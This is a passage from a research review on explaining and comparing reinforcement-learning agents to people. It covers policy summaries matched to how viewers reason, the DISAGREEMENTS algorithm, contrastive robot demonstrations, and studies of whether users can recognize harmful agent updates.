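so the program predicts the drug for both. The only shown patient that C resembles is D, who got no drug. But C resembles B more, and B resembles A, so A's treatment spreads to C through a patient the summary never showed.

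A person looking at the same summary could not do this, because they would not know that B existed. They would probably compare C with D and predict no drug, so the program is only a rough model of a person who copies.

The selection program builds a summary for this learner one state at a time. It tries adding each remaining state with the agent's true action, recalculates the predictions for all the others, and keeps the state that leaves the fewest errors. This tends to favor typical states, because showing a typical patient can correct the predictions for many similar ones, while showing a patient unlike any other corrects almost nothing else. The program also counts every error equally, whether it concerns an emergency or a state where the choice hardly matters. HIGHLIGHTS uses nearly the opposite criteria, favoring states where the choice of action matters most.

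### The cost of a mismatch in simulation

The researchers ran both learners in three environments:

- The gridworld was a 9 × 9 board of colored tiles. Each of the five colors was worth a different amount to the agent, from −100 to 100.
- The Pac-Man board was 6 × 7, with one ghost and a single pellet that had walls on three sides.
- The HIV simulator described a patient by six measurements, and the agent gave one drug, the other, both or neither.

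Imitation was more accurate than reward inference in Pac-Man and the HIV task, but less accurate in the gridworld. There, the imitation learner received only the colors of a tile and its neighbors, and could not plan a route to a valuable tile farther away.

Each learner generally did best with the summary designed for it. One exception was the reward learner in Pac-Man, which did about as well with the imitation-based summary. In the HIV task, the imitation learner predicted many actions wrongly from one reward-based summary, yet the policy it reconstructed earned nearly as much reward as the agent's own. Its errors must have been mostly in states where a wrong action reduced the reward only slightly.

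In the earlier simulations in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found that some summaries for Pac-Man and the HIV task tolerated a mismatch better than others. They found no such summaries for the gridworld. A designer who doesn't know how viewers will reason could look for a summary that tolerates a mismatch well.

For the study with people, the researchers picked one summary of each type and nine test states for both the HIV task and the gridworld. The table gives the share of actions that the simulated learners predicted correctly from these summaries.

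| Task | Summary designed for | Learner | Nine test states | All unshown states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIV | Imitation | Imitation | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| HIV | Imitation | Reward | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| HIV | Reward | Imitation | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| HIV | Reward | Reward | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Gridworld | Imitation | Imitation | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Gridworld | Imitation | Reward | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Gridworld | Reward | Imitation | 0.11 | 0.24 |
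| Gridworld | Reward | Reward | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The learners got between three and seven fewer of the nine test states right when the summary didn't match their method. But Lage and colleagues had chosen these states partly because they showed the effect of a mismatch, and in one case the states exaggerate it. With the reward-based HIV summary, the imitation learner was right in only 33% of the test states but in 76% of all unshown states. Switching to the imitation-based summary would double the accuracy of a viewer who imitates on the test states, but raise it only from 76% to 89% across all unshown states.

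### What people predicted

The researchers recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one summary for one task and had to pass a quiz on the instructions. They made three practice predictions and then nine that counted, with the summary on the screen throughout. They could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for accuracy. Afterward, they described how they had made their predictions.

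In the HIV task, each state was shown as a bar chart of the six measurements with the treatment written above it. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements so that medical knowledge would not help. The summaries had 12 states. In the gridworld, people saw the whole board, with the agent's actions marked on 24 tiles.

| Task | Imitation-based summary | Reward-based summary | Guessing |
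| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIV | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Gridworld | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The difference in the HIV task was statistically significant (p < 0.001) and amounted to about one more correct answer out of nine. The difference in the gridworld was not significant (p = 0.24). People did better than guessing with every summary, but even in the best condition they got more than half of the answers wrong.

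### Copying treatments and looking for goals

In the HIV task, 78% of participants said they had matched the new charts to similar ones in the summary. Only one described anything like inferring a goal. Planning as the agent does requires knowing what the actions do, which was harder to work out in the HIV task than in the gridworld. The reward-based summary gave some clues because it showed how the six bars changed from one step to the next. The one participant who described a goal had seen that summary. A participant who saw the other summary was "unsure what each bar represents (good or bad?)".

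In the gridworld, people knew that moving right leads to the tile on the right, and 27% described working out the agent's goal. Most of them noticed that it headed for the nearest blue tile and stopped there. Another 15% described matching tiles or following nearby arrows, and the remaining answers were too vague to classify. Those who described a goal predicted 66% of the actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who described matching (p < 0.001).

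People chose their own strategies, and the two groups had only 20 and 11 members, so the difference doesn't establish that looking for a goal works better. People who noticed the blue tiles had a goal to describe, and those who looked for a goal without finding one may have resorted to copying. The 66% may therefore come from having found the right answer rather than from the strategy itself.

People who described a goal also did equally well with either summary, whereas the simulated reward learner scored 1.00 with one and 0.22 with the other. Perhaps these people did not try to estimate the value of every color and needed only to see that the agent preferred blue, which both summaries made clear enough.

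The classification is uncertain. One researcher sorted the answers and a second checked the result, which is a weaker test than having two people sort them independently. A participant who "decided by the surrounding arrows" counted as copying, but one who "looked at the arrows around the boxes" counted as unclear.

The summary may also have influenced participants' strategy. In the published list of answers, 12 of the 16 classified gridworld participants who saw the reward-based summary described a goal, compared with eight of the 18 who saw the imitation-based one. The reward-based summary showed paths of four moves, which may have made it easier to see where the agent was heading. These numbers are small, but if the effect is real, a designer choosing a summary to suit the viewer's way of reasoning cannot assume that way of reasoning is fixed.

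### Was it the match that helped?

Most people in the HIV task copied, and they did better with the summary designed for copying. That fits the researchers' conclusion that matching the summary to the viewer can improve predictions. But the researchers tested only one summary of each type, and the two summaries differed in other ways.

The imitation-based summary showed 12 separate states, while the reward-based one showed four sequences of three consecutive states. A patient's measurements at one step probably resemble those at the next, so people who saw the reward-based summary may have had fewer distinct charts to compare with the new ones. If so, 12 varied states chosen without any model of the viewer might have worked as well as the imitation-based summary. No participants saw randomly chosen or deliberately varied states, so the study cannot rule this out.

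The contrast between the two tasks also has more than one possible explanation. Lage and colleagues suggest that people copy more when a task is unfamiliar. The HIV task was less familiar than the gridworld, but its actions also had less predictable effects, and people saw charts instead of a map. Any of these differences could have discouraged people from looking for a goal.

### Features the agent ignored

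According to the gridworld instructions, the agent navigated only by tile color, but some people still used position to predict its actions. One thought the agent was "trying to get to the center of the screen", and another chose the direction in which most arrows in the same column pointed.

These habits may have helped people predict the agent's actions. With mismatched summaries, the simulated learners got between 11% and 22% of the gridworld test states right, while people got 37% or 38% with either summary. Neighboring tiles often lie on the way to the same blue tile, so following the nearby arrows is a reasonable guess on that board. The same habit would not help on a board with the colors rearranged. All the test states came from the board in the summary, so a correct answer did not show that someone could predict the agent on other boards.

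In the HIV task, some participants compared patients by the outline of their bar charts, and one looked for "an inverse parabola". The outline depended on the order in which the researchers arranged the six bars, which did not affect the agent's choices. Two patients who looked alike to a participant might therefore have differed in the ways that determined their treatment. Even if a program selects the ideal examples for someone who copies the action from the most similar example, it can mislead them if it measures similarity differently than they do.

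### Finding out how a viewer reasons

People's strategies also vary with the number of demonstrations they see. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021), 162 people watched simulated robots and predicted their paths in new environments. Two coders independently sorted participants' voluntary comments and agreed on 79% of them. Among people who had seen two or three demonstrations per task, 32% of comments suggested reward inference, compared with 68% among those who had seen five. Of the 15 people who commented more than once, four appeared to change strategy during the study.

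Lee and colleagues warn that their tutorials, which explained what affected the robots' rewards, may have encouraged people to infer rewards. Even so, the examples that were most informative for an exact reward learner did not help people more. People who saw them predicted 61% of the paths correctly, compared with 65% and 67% for those who saw less informative examples, and the differences were not significant. Viewers may infer rewards much less precisely than the program assumes, so knowing that they infer rewards is not enough to choose examples for them.

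Another approach is to test viewers before choosing what to show them. *PPS* (Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, 2024) describes a program that starts with a list of policies a person might believe a robot follows. It quizzes the person on what the robot will do in certain states, estimates which policies they have in mind, and picks examples to correct their beliefs. In a study with 30 students, those who got personalized examples averaged 86% on questions about a navigation robot's priorities, compared with 71% for those who got standard ones. For a rescue robot, the scores were 88% and 77%.

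The quizzes did not always identify what people believed. In a preliminary study, Qian and colleagues told 33 people what each robot was trying to do, then used the program to infer from their quiz answers which policy they had in mind. It picked the intended policy for 12 people in the rescue task and two in the navigation task, though it often picked a very similar one. Some people's answers did not fit the description they had read, so not every mismatch was due to an error in the program.

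The program estimates each person's beliefs separately, but it assumes that everyone learns from examples in the same way, by shifting belief among the policies on the program's list. A person who matches the outlines of bar charts may not be following any of those policies.

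## The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm and contrasts between two agents

Someone choosing between two agents could watch a separate summary of each, as people did in the Pac-Man experiments. Amitai and Amir (2022) argue in *I Don't Think So* that this works badly when both agents are fairly good. HIGHLIGHTS shows the states where an agent's choice matters most, and two good agents may agree on which states those are and on what to do in them. Two self-driving cars might both brake for a child and stop at a red light, so their summaries would look alike even if only one of the cars tailgates.

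Summaries that look different can be just as unhelpful. If one shows an agent merging in heavy traffic and the other shows a second agent driving on an empty mountain road, the viewer can't tell how the second agent would have merged, or whether the difference in driving comes from the agents or the roads.

Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS algorithm makes a joint summary of two agents from situations in which they act differently. The agents can be rival products or, as in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), old and new versions of the same product.

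### How the algorithm finds disagreements

A state s is a disagreement state if the two policies choose different actions in it:

π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s).

Most environments have too many states to check, so the algorithm looks for disagreements while the agents run in a simulator. It makes one agent the Leader and the other the Disagreer. Each always takes the action with its highest Q-value.

1. The Leader plays. In each state, the program also looks up what the Disagreer would do there.
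2. If the two actions differ, the program saves the state and lets the Disagreer play on alone for h steps.
3. The program records where the Disagreer went, then restores the saved state.
4. The Leader continues from that state with its own action. Its next h steps are the other half of the comparison.
5. After ten simulated games, the agents swap roles and the program runs again.

The agents swap roles because the Leader determines which situations come up. If a cautious car leads, it may never get close enough to another car for the program to record what either agent would do at close range.

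Each clip shows the approach to the disagreement, then both agents on screen at once as their paths diverge. In Amitai and Amir's experiments, each summary had five clips, which showed the agents diverging for five steps in Frogger and ten on a simulated highway.

### Scoring a disagreement

Ten games can contain far more disagreements than a summary has room for, so the program has to rank them. It cannot compare the agents' Q-values directly, because one agent's might run from −200 to 800 and the other's from 0 to 10. It therefore rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1:

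Q′ = (Q − min Q) / (max Q − min Q),

where the minimum and maximum are taken over all of that agent's states and actions. A Q-value of 300 for the first agent and 5 for the second both become 0.5. This puts the numbers on the same scale but does not make the agents equally good judges. A weak agent that has never got far in a game may give 0.9 to a position that a strong agent considers mediocre.

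An agent's value for a state is its highest Q′ there. The program adds the two agents' values together, V(s) = V_L(s) + V_D(s), and compares the states that the agents reach after h steps:

importance = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|,

where s_L is the Leader's end state and s_D is the Disagreer's. Here are three examples, with the Leader's value first in each sum:

| What happens | Leader's end state | Disagreer's end state | Importance |
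| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Leader gets somewhere better | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 1.2 |
| The cars overtake on different sides | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | 0 |
| The agents want different things | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | 0 |

The score is high when both agents rate one agent's final position above the other's. It is zero for the overtaking cars because they end up in equally good positions, so a viewer would learn little from the clip.

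The zero in the last row is a flaw. Each agent rates its own result highly and the other's very poorly, and this is probably the disagreement a buyer most needs to know about. But the opposite ratings cancel out when they are added, so the algorithm treats this disagreement as no more important than the choice of which side to overtake on.

The first version of the paper, *I Don't Think So* by Amitai and Amir (2021), describes a measure that would have caught this. It looks only at the state where the agents disagree and adds up how much each agent prefers its own action to the other's. If each agent puts 0.8 of its confidence in its own action and 0.1 in the other's, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Amitai and Amir rejected this measure because an agent's confidence can misrepresent how much a choice matters. Two agents might overtake a car on opposite sides, each with the same confidence as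 above. This would also score 1.4, even though they reach the same position a few seconds later. Comparing end states avoids such false alarms but also misses real differences in the agents' preferences.

To avoid repetition, the program also rejects clips that begin or end in the same state as another clip or overlap too much with it. It leaves out a disagreement if the agents are back in the same state just before the clip ends.

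### Choosing the better Frogger player

Amitai and Amir used software from Sequeira and Gervasio's study to train three agents to play Frogger. The expert agent averaged 110,000 points. An agent that was worse at seeing approaching cars averaged 55,000, and one that had trained for half as long averaged 50,000.

The 74 participants chose the better player in each of the three pairs and earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. About half saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent. The others saw two DISAGREEMENTS videos, one with each agent as the Leader. HIGHLIGHTS selected clips using the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values, as in Huber and colleagues' study.

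The 2021 version reports effect sizes as rank-biserial correlations. When an answer can only be right or wrong, this correlation equals the difference between the two groups' success rates, so it can be read as percentage points.

| Agents compared | Average scores | Gain from DISAGREEMENTS | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert and limited vision | 110,000 and 55,000 | 49 points | < 0.0001 |
| Expert and half-trained | 110,000 and 50,000 | 49 points | < 0.0001 |
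| Limited vision and half-trained | 55,000 and 50,000 | 24 points | 0.018 |

These large gains also show how badly people did with HIGHLIGHTS. A gain of 49 percentage points means that the HIGHLIGHTS group was right at most 51% of the time, essentially no better than guessing, even though the expert agent scored about twice as much as either of the other agents.

The result for the two weaker agents is less certain because each average came from only ten games. A gap of 5,000 points could be partly luck, so the answer counted as correct may be wrong.

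People were no more confident or satisfied with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.17 for satisfaction). In 2021, Amitai and Amir compared confidence only among people who had chosen correctly, because confidence in a wrong answer is undesirable. They found no significant difference in this comparison either.

### The hesitant frog

The participants' written explanations suggest why HIGHLIGHTS did so badly. One participant wrote that the expert "seems very indecisive" and that the half-trained agent "seems to have a plan." Amitai and Amir trace this impression to one of the expert's five clips, in which the frog jumps back and forth between logs.

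A viewer who sees only that clip cannot tell if the frog is dithering or waiting for a safe way across. Seeing another frog in the same place would help. The hesitation would look like patience if the other frog jumped straight ahead and drowned, but like a fault if it got across safely. Separate summaries don't show this comparison, so viewers have to judge the frog by what a sensible person would do in its position.

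People who saw DISAGREEMENTS clips compared the agents' moves more often. One person preferred "the path" that the expert was taking, and another thought the expert's moves were slightly stronger.

The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the choice of situations, because the two kinds of video differed in other ways. The DISAGREEMENTS videos showed both frogs in the same place at the same time. They also showed each frog in ten clips instead of five, and Amitai and Amir slowed them down because following two frogs is hard. Perhaps any clips of two frogs starting from the same place would have helped, but no group saw randomly chosen clips of that kind.

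### Telling drivers apart on a highway

The second experiment used agents with different goals. All three earned rewards for avoiding collisions, but they differed in what else they earned rewards for:

- ClearLane earned them for driving fast and keeping far behind the car in front.
- SocialDistance earned them for staying away from all nearby cars.
- FastRight earned them for driving fast and keeping to the rightmost lane, which was at the bottom of the screen.

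Forty-five people compared FastRight with each of the other two agents. Amitai and Amir left out the remaining pair because both agents' rewards depended on distance. For each pair, participants answered two questions about which agent showed more of a certain trait, and the agents' reward functions determined the correct answers. This time, every participant saw both kinds of summary.

DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS for FastRight and SocialDistance (p = 0.014), but mostly by accident. All five clips that HIGHLIGHTS picked for SocialDistance happened to show it in the bottom lane. Viewers presumably took this for a preference, although FastRight was the agent with a reason to be there. With so few clips, this can happen by chance, and viewers could not have known it from the clips alone.

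The clips in the joint summary could mislead people too. On one question about ClearLane and FastRight, people did worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly (p = 0.187). In some of the clips, ClearLane had no other cars in its lane, so it could go faster than FastRight, and people thought it gave less priority to keeping its distance. But its rewards encouraged it to speed up in an empty lane. Starting both cars from the same place did not help viewers see why one drove faster.

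The results are too weak to establish Amitai and Amir's conclusion that DISAGREEMENTS was at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for this task. A difference that is not statistically significant could still be real, and the one clear gain depended on an unlucky set of clips.

The importance score may partly explain the weaker results. Suppose FastRight moves into a busy right lane while SocialDistance moves into an empty one on the left. Each agent assigns a high value to its own position and a low value to the other's, so the score is close to zero and the clip is unlikely to make the summary, even though it would clearly show how the two agents differ. In Frogger the agents all had the same goal, so the problem hardly arose.

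Amitai and Amir had expected people to prefer the joint summaries, citing social science findings that people like explanations that contrast one thing with another. Most participants found the two methods equally useful. Among the rest, more thought DISAGREEMENTS was helpful and had less irrelevant material, but more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasant to watch.

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) also found no inherent preference for contrastive explanations. On at least one measure, participants generally preferred a complete explanation of a policy when it was no longer than the contrastive one. There was no significant difference when the contrastive explanation was much shorter. Contrasts may therefore be useful mainly when a complete explanation would be too long, which is nearly always true for the agents in these studies.

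### Separating goals from ability

*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) looks for the disagreements that the sums do not show. It is the only other work that Saulières lists as a comparison of two policies. It distinguishes between agents that differ because one is better at the task and agents that differ because they have different preferences.

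They collect disagreements in the same way as Amitai and Amir, then keep only those that meet three conditions:

- Both agents are confident in their choice. The program turns each agent's Q-values into probabilities proportional to e^Q, and the average of the two highest probabilities has to exceed 0.8.
- The agents' rescaled values for the state where they disagree differ by less than 0.1.
- The Leader's value for its own end state and the Disagreer's value for its own end state differ by less than 0.1.

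The last condition reverses the ranking in the earlier table. When the agents have different goals, each values its own end state at 0.9, so the difference is 0 and the program can keep the disagreement. The program discards the disagreement when the Leader simply reaches a better state, because the Leader values its end state at 0.9 and the Disagreer values its own at only 0.2.

Gajcin and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into a lane with another car in it. They compared a cautious policy, which merged behind the other car, with four policies that gave increasing weight to making progress. Each comparison used 1,000 simulated drives.

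| Weight on progress | Where the car merged | Disagreements with the cautious policy | Disagreements about goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Behind | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | In front | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | In front | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | In front | 2,756 | 927 |

The method found disagreements about goals only for the policies that merged in front. It found none between two policies trained with the same rewards, or between a trained policy and one that had barely learned to drive.

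Two policies with the same rewards and amount of training still chose different actions between 1,843 and 2,910 times. A difference in action is therefore very weak evidence that two agents differ in a way a buyer would care about. A summary of disagreements also depends heavily on how the program ranks or filters them.

The confidence condition is less strict than its threshold of 0.8 suggests. With five actions, an agent meets it if it values its preferred action at 3 more than each of the others, a small margin in a task where a successful merge earned 1,000. Gajcin and colleagues also set the thresholds by hand, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

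The researchers' program compared the end states of the selected disagreements and, instead of showing clips, produced a sentence saying that one policy prefers states with smaller x, y, h and v and larger u than the other, where the letters stand for the car's position, heading, speed and steering angle. They did not test this sentence on people, but most buyers would probably learn more from seeing one car merge in front and the other behind.

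### Agents with continuous actions

DISAGREEMENTS requires agents that choose from a short list of actions. Two robots that can move at any speed in any direction will almost never choose exactly the same action, so nearly every state would count as a disagreement. A designer could ignore differences below some threshold, but the summary would then depend on that threshold, and the designer would have to adjust it for every new task.

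Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, measure how different the actions are instead. If an action is a list of m numbers, the action divergence in a state is

d_a = Σᵢ (π₁(s)[i] − π₂(s)[i])²,

with the sum running over the m numbers. Suppose one robot's velocity is (1, 0) and the other's is (0.8, 0.6). The divergence is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4.

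Action divergence alone can pick clips in which nothing seems to happen. Imagine two robots on a line, one stepping right, left, right, left while the other does the opposite. Their actions differ as much as possible at every step, but neither gets anywhere, and after an even number of steps both are back where they started. Du and colleagues therefore add the state divergence, which is the same sum of squares calculated for the robots' final states. A clip's total score is

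Σₜ d_a + α d_s,

where the first part adds up the action divergence over the clip, d_s is the state divergence when either robot reaches its goal, and α sets how much the ending counts. If time runs out before either robot arrives, the designer can supply some other score for the ending.

They also search for situations instead of waiting for them to come up. In their test, each of two robots had to cross a space without touching any of the ten people moving around in it. The program controlled the people and ran both robots against identical crowd movements. It searched for the highest-scoring crowd movements with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones.

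The score does not measure which robot is better, and two equally good routes could be far apart. But both robots had the same goal, and the state divergence was measured when one of them reached it. A large value would usually mean that the other still had a long way to go, a gap that is easy to see and interpret.

### Ranking robots in a crowd

The three robots in Du and colleagues' study were copies of one neural network saved at different points in its training, with average rewards of 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5. Forty people watched short videos of two robots at a time and picked the better robot. They then watched videos of all three pairs and ranked the robots. Some videos came from the search, while others showed the robots with randomly chosen crowd movements.

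| Task | Random crowds | Searched crowds | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking the better of two robots | 54% | 95% | 50% |
| Ranking all three correctly | 30% | 65% | 17% |

This helps answer the question that the Frogger experiment left open. The videos with random crowds also showed two robots heading for the same goal, yet people did little better than guessing. For these robots, at least, people needed to see a situation that brought out the difference between the two agents, not just the agents side by side. The evidence comes from only one task and very few videos, since the search supplied one clip for each pair of robots at each of two starting positions. Du and colleagues did not compare their method with DISAGREEMENTS or HIGHLIGHTS.

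People also found the searched videos easier to judge. They rated the choice "very easy" 56% of the time, compared with 28% for random crowds.

The searched videos helped most with comparing good robots. After ranking all three robots, about 80% of people agreed that these videos made it easy to tell their middle robot from their best one, compared with 35% for videos of random crowds. The random videos did slightly better for telling the worst robot from the middle one, at 80% compared with about 70%. Du and colleagues suggest that good robots behave alike in most situations, so people can't tell from ordinary scenes which is better. However, people gave these ratings based on their own rankings, which were usually wrong when they had watched random crowds.

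### How often a difference comes up

A program that searches for the greatest contrast may find a crowd that the robots would almost never meet. DISAGREEMENTS shows only situations that came up in its simulated games, but its ranking doesn't account for how common they are. With either method, a buyer could choose an agent because of a difference that rarely matters.

Jun Ki Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, proposes a score that takes this into account. It measures how much the total reward, counted from the start, would change if the agent followed its own policy until it reached state s and then switched to the other policy for good:

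impact(s) = V(own policy throughout) − V(own policy until s, then the other).

If the switch would lower the score by 100 points in a state the agent reaches once in 1,000 runs, the impact is 0.1. If it would lower the score by 5 points in a state the agent reaches in half its runs, the impact is 2.5, so the second state is better to show.

Lee tried the impact score on a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, comparing the best policy with one that always took the shortest path. The impact score picked a square next to the start, while two simpler scores, which ignored how likely the agent was to reach a state, picked a square beside the lava. Lee calculated the impact score by working through every state in the grid, so using it for robots in a crowd would require an approximation.

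## Judging whether an updated agent got better or worse

When a company replaces an agent with a new version, users may not notice the change without help. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025), 252 people searched for matches to Civil War portraits with either an old or a new face-recognition model, without being told which. The old model returned an average of 378 results and the new one 20. But when people said whether the model had changed since their previous search, they were right only 49% of the time. Most searches used a new portrait, so people could not easily tell a change in the model from a change in the task.

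In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat studied people who knew about the update because they had asked for it. Participants corrected an agent's mistakes, then decided whether to accept a new version. The researchers wanted to know which demonstration would best help participants recognize an update that had made the agent worse.

### The game and the six policies

The agent moved around a grid with colored balls, patches of lava and a goal. It could go forward, turn left, turn right or pick up a ball. A game ended when it reached the goal or had taken 70 steps. All participants used the same scoring rule:

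| Event | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Collecting a blue ball | 4 |
| Collecting a green ball | 2 |
| Collecting a red ball | −2 |
| Entering lava | −3 |
| Each step | −0.1 |

By this rule, crossing one lava tile to save ten steps is a mistake, because it costs 3 points and saves 1.

Before the study, the researchers trained six policies, each with different reward weights for these events. Some policies were trained with a large penalty for lava and others with a small one, and the rewards for the balls also differed. A policy could therefore earn high rewards under its own weights and still score badly in the game.

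Each "update" replaced the agent's policy with another of the six, so the agent did not learn from participants' corrections. This saved retraining time, but the study therefore did not test the kinds of changes that retraining on a few corrections would produce.

### Five rounds of corrections

In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play on one board. They then reviewed the recording and entered their preferred action wherever they disagreed with the agent. The program compared a group of policies similar to the current one and picked the policy that matched the most corrections.

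Suppose someone corrected four moves, and one candidate would have made three of the suggested moves while another would have made only one. The program would offer the first candidate, even if that candidate had a preference for red balls that never showed because none were near its path.

What participants saw next depended on their group:

- The control group (69 people) read a notice about the update and got the new policy automatically.
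- The same-board group (62 people) watched the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- The random-board group (76 people) watched them on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
- The contrasting-board group (73 people) watched them on the board where their scores differed most.

The researchers call the last of these a salient-contrast demonstration. This method chooses what to show using the game's scoring rule, whereas DISAGREEMENTS uses the agents' own Q-values. Everyone who saw a demonstration could accept or reject the update, and the researchers had warned them that updates could make the agent worse.

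These 280 people were what remained of 308 recruits after the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check or gave no relevant corrections.

### Which updates people accepted

Participants made one choice per round, which the researchers scored in two ways. A choice was locally correct if the chosen policy scored higher on the board the participant had corrected, and generally correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score across all 18 boards. Some choices were correct by only one of these measures.

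By the general standard, the contrasting-board group was significantly more accurate than the same-board group (p = 0.003) and the random-board group (p < 0.0001). Its advantage over the same-board group came mostly from updates that made the policy worse overall or no better. For those updates, 72.7% of choices in the contrasting-board group were correct, compared with 42.0% in the same-board group (p = 0.0002). When the new policy was better overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

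By the local standard, the same-board group did best. When an update helped, 89.8% of that group's choices were correct, compared with 77.7% in the contrasting-board group (p = 0.004). When an update did not help, there was no reliable difference.

The p-values probably overstate the certainty of these results, because the tests treated choices as independent even though some came from the same person. The figures for harmful updates are consistent with 56 correct choices out of 77 and 29 out of 69, and both totals are larger than the number of people in either group. Still, the gap of 31 percentage points is probably too large to be explained by repeated choices from the same people.

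### Why the familiar board was misleading

The same-board group could see whether the agent had stopped making the mistakes they had corrected. This was weak evidence of how the agent would behave on other boards, because the program had picked the new policy for agreeing with those corrections.

In the control group, 74% of updates raised the agent's score on the corrected board, but only 65% raised its average over the 18 boards. At least 9% of the updates, or about a quarter of those that did not help overall, must therefore have helped on the corrected board. Someone who compared the two policies perfectly, but only on that board, would have accepted all of these.

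The same-board group accepted 58% of the harmful updates. Some of the difference between 58% and a quarter may be due to updates that looked better on the corrected board, since a quarter is only the minimum share of such updates. The rest could come from misreading the demonstration or from a tendency to assume that updates help. Solomon and colleagues emphasize the latter, but the experiment cannot separate it from the other explanations. It also cannot show whether people were biased toward their own corrections, because no group judged updates based on someone else's.

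The random-board group did worse than the contrasting-board group, so an unfamiliar board was not enough to solve the problem. Random crowds had been similarly unhelpful for comparing Du and colleagues' robots.

### Do people assume that updates help?

Other evidence suggests that people favor revised versions. In *The Revision Bias*, a 2019 working paper, Garcia-Rada and colleagues found that business students rated their revised résumés more highly the more they had changed them. Other people did not share this view, but they preferred the originals when the researchers swapped the labels so that the originals appeared to be the revisions.

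In the gridworld, it was reasonable to start by assuming that an update had helped. If the control group's rate applied to everyone, a person who accepted every update would have been right about 65% of the time by the general standard. But that person would also have accepted every harmful update, so average accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether a demonstration helps people reject them.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that correcting an object-detection system made people trust it less and think it less accurate, whether or not it had improved (*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*).

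*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), by the same researchers, extended this work. In one experiment, 107 people checked a system that found faces in photographs. It was right 80% of the time in all three rounds, but people's estimates of its accuracy fell. Those who redrew the boxes around faces were more inclined to think the system had got worse than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Telling people that the system was updating between rounds made no significant difference.

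In two further experiments, people checked a system that classified passages from history and computer science textbooks. Its accuracy again stayed at 80%, but this time people thought it had improved. Even those given no reason to expect an update thought this, so confidence in their own feedback cannot explain the whole effect.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember an obvious error better after correcting it, while choosing the words most relevant to a topic is partly a matter of opinion and may lead people to accept the system's reasoning. The gridworld results don't fully fit this explanation, because the mistakes there were also fairly easy to spot, yet the same-board group accepted most of the harmful updates. But the gridworld participants watched two versions and chose one, while the other participants estimated the accuracy of a single system over time.

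### Trust and satisfaction

After the fifth round, participants chose whether to play one more game themselves or let the agent play it, and their bonus depended on the score. The contrasting-board group delegated most often. The test statistics imply that its rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the random-board group's (p = 0.02), 13 points higher than the same-board group's (p = 0.068) and 12 points higher than the control group's (p = 0.078). Only the first difference was statistically significant, even with one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the expected direction.

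Delegating more does not necessarily mean judging better. The contrasting-board group provides stronger evidence of good judgment, because people in it who delegated had better agents than those who did not (p = 0.006). No other group showed this pattern. But whether delegating was the right decision also depended on how well each person would have played, and the analysis compared agents only with one another. On average, participants in every group rated the agent as less skilled than themselves.

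The contrasting-board group ended up with agents that scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group (p = 0.037) and 8.11 in the control group (p < 0.0001). The comparison with the control group exaggerates the value of the demonstration, because people in that group could not reject a bad update.

Ratings of the demonstrations hardly reflected these differences. Average satisfaction did not differ significantly between the same-board (4.98), contrasting-board (4.90) and random-board (4.61) groups. The same-board group agreed most strongly that the demonstrations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent (5.06, compared with 4.55 and 4.47 in the other two groups; p = 0.042 for both comparisons).

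They had good reason to agree, since they had watched the agent repeat the situation they corrected. But a designer who relied on this rating would choose the demonstration that let through most of the harmful updates. Solomon and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of demonstration so that people can see both the effect of their feedback and its wider consequences.

### Finding a revealing test without a known score

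The program had to score both policies on many boards to find the contrasting one, so it could have just reported which policy had the higher average. A demonstration adds more when people care about something the score leaves out, such as whether a car's driving feels comfortable. But then the example with the largest difference in score may be the wrong one to show them. The study avoided this problem by giving everyone the same scoring rule.

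Even with a perfect scoring rule, the most contrasting board can be unrepresentative. Suppose an update gains half a point on 17 of 18 boards and loses 4 points on the other. Its average score rises by 0.25 points, but the demonstration would show the loss, and a sensible viewer would probably reject the update. Stating that the new policy did better on 17 of the 18 boards would help prevent this mistake.

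When no one knows where two versions differ most, a designer could use a varied set of tests instead. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, tried this with 36 plant nursery workers, who taught a robot arm to remove plants from a tray. The tray had 100 positions, and the teachers judged from a few attempts what the robot could do in the rest. Efficiency was the percentage of positions the robot mastered divided by the number of demonstrations, so a robot that mastered 80 positions after four demonstrations would score 20%.

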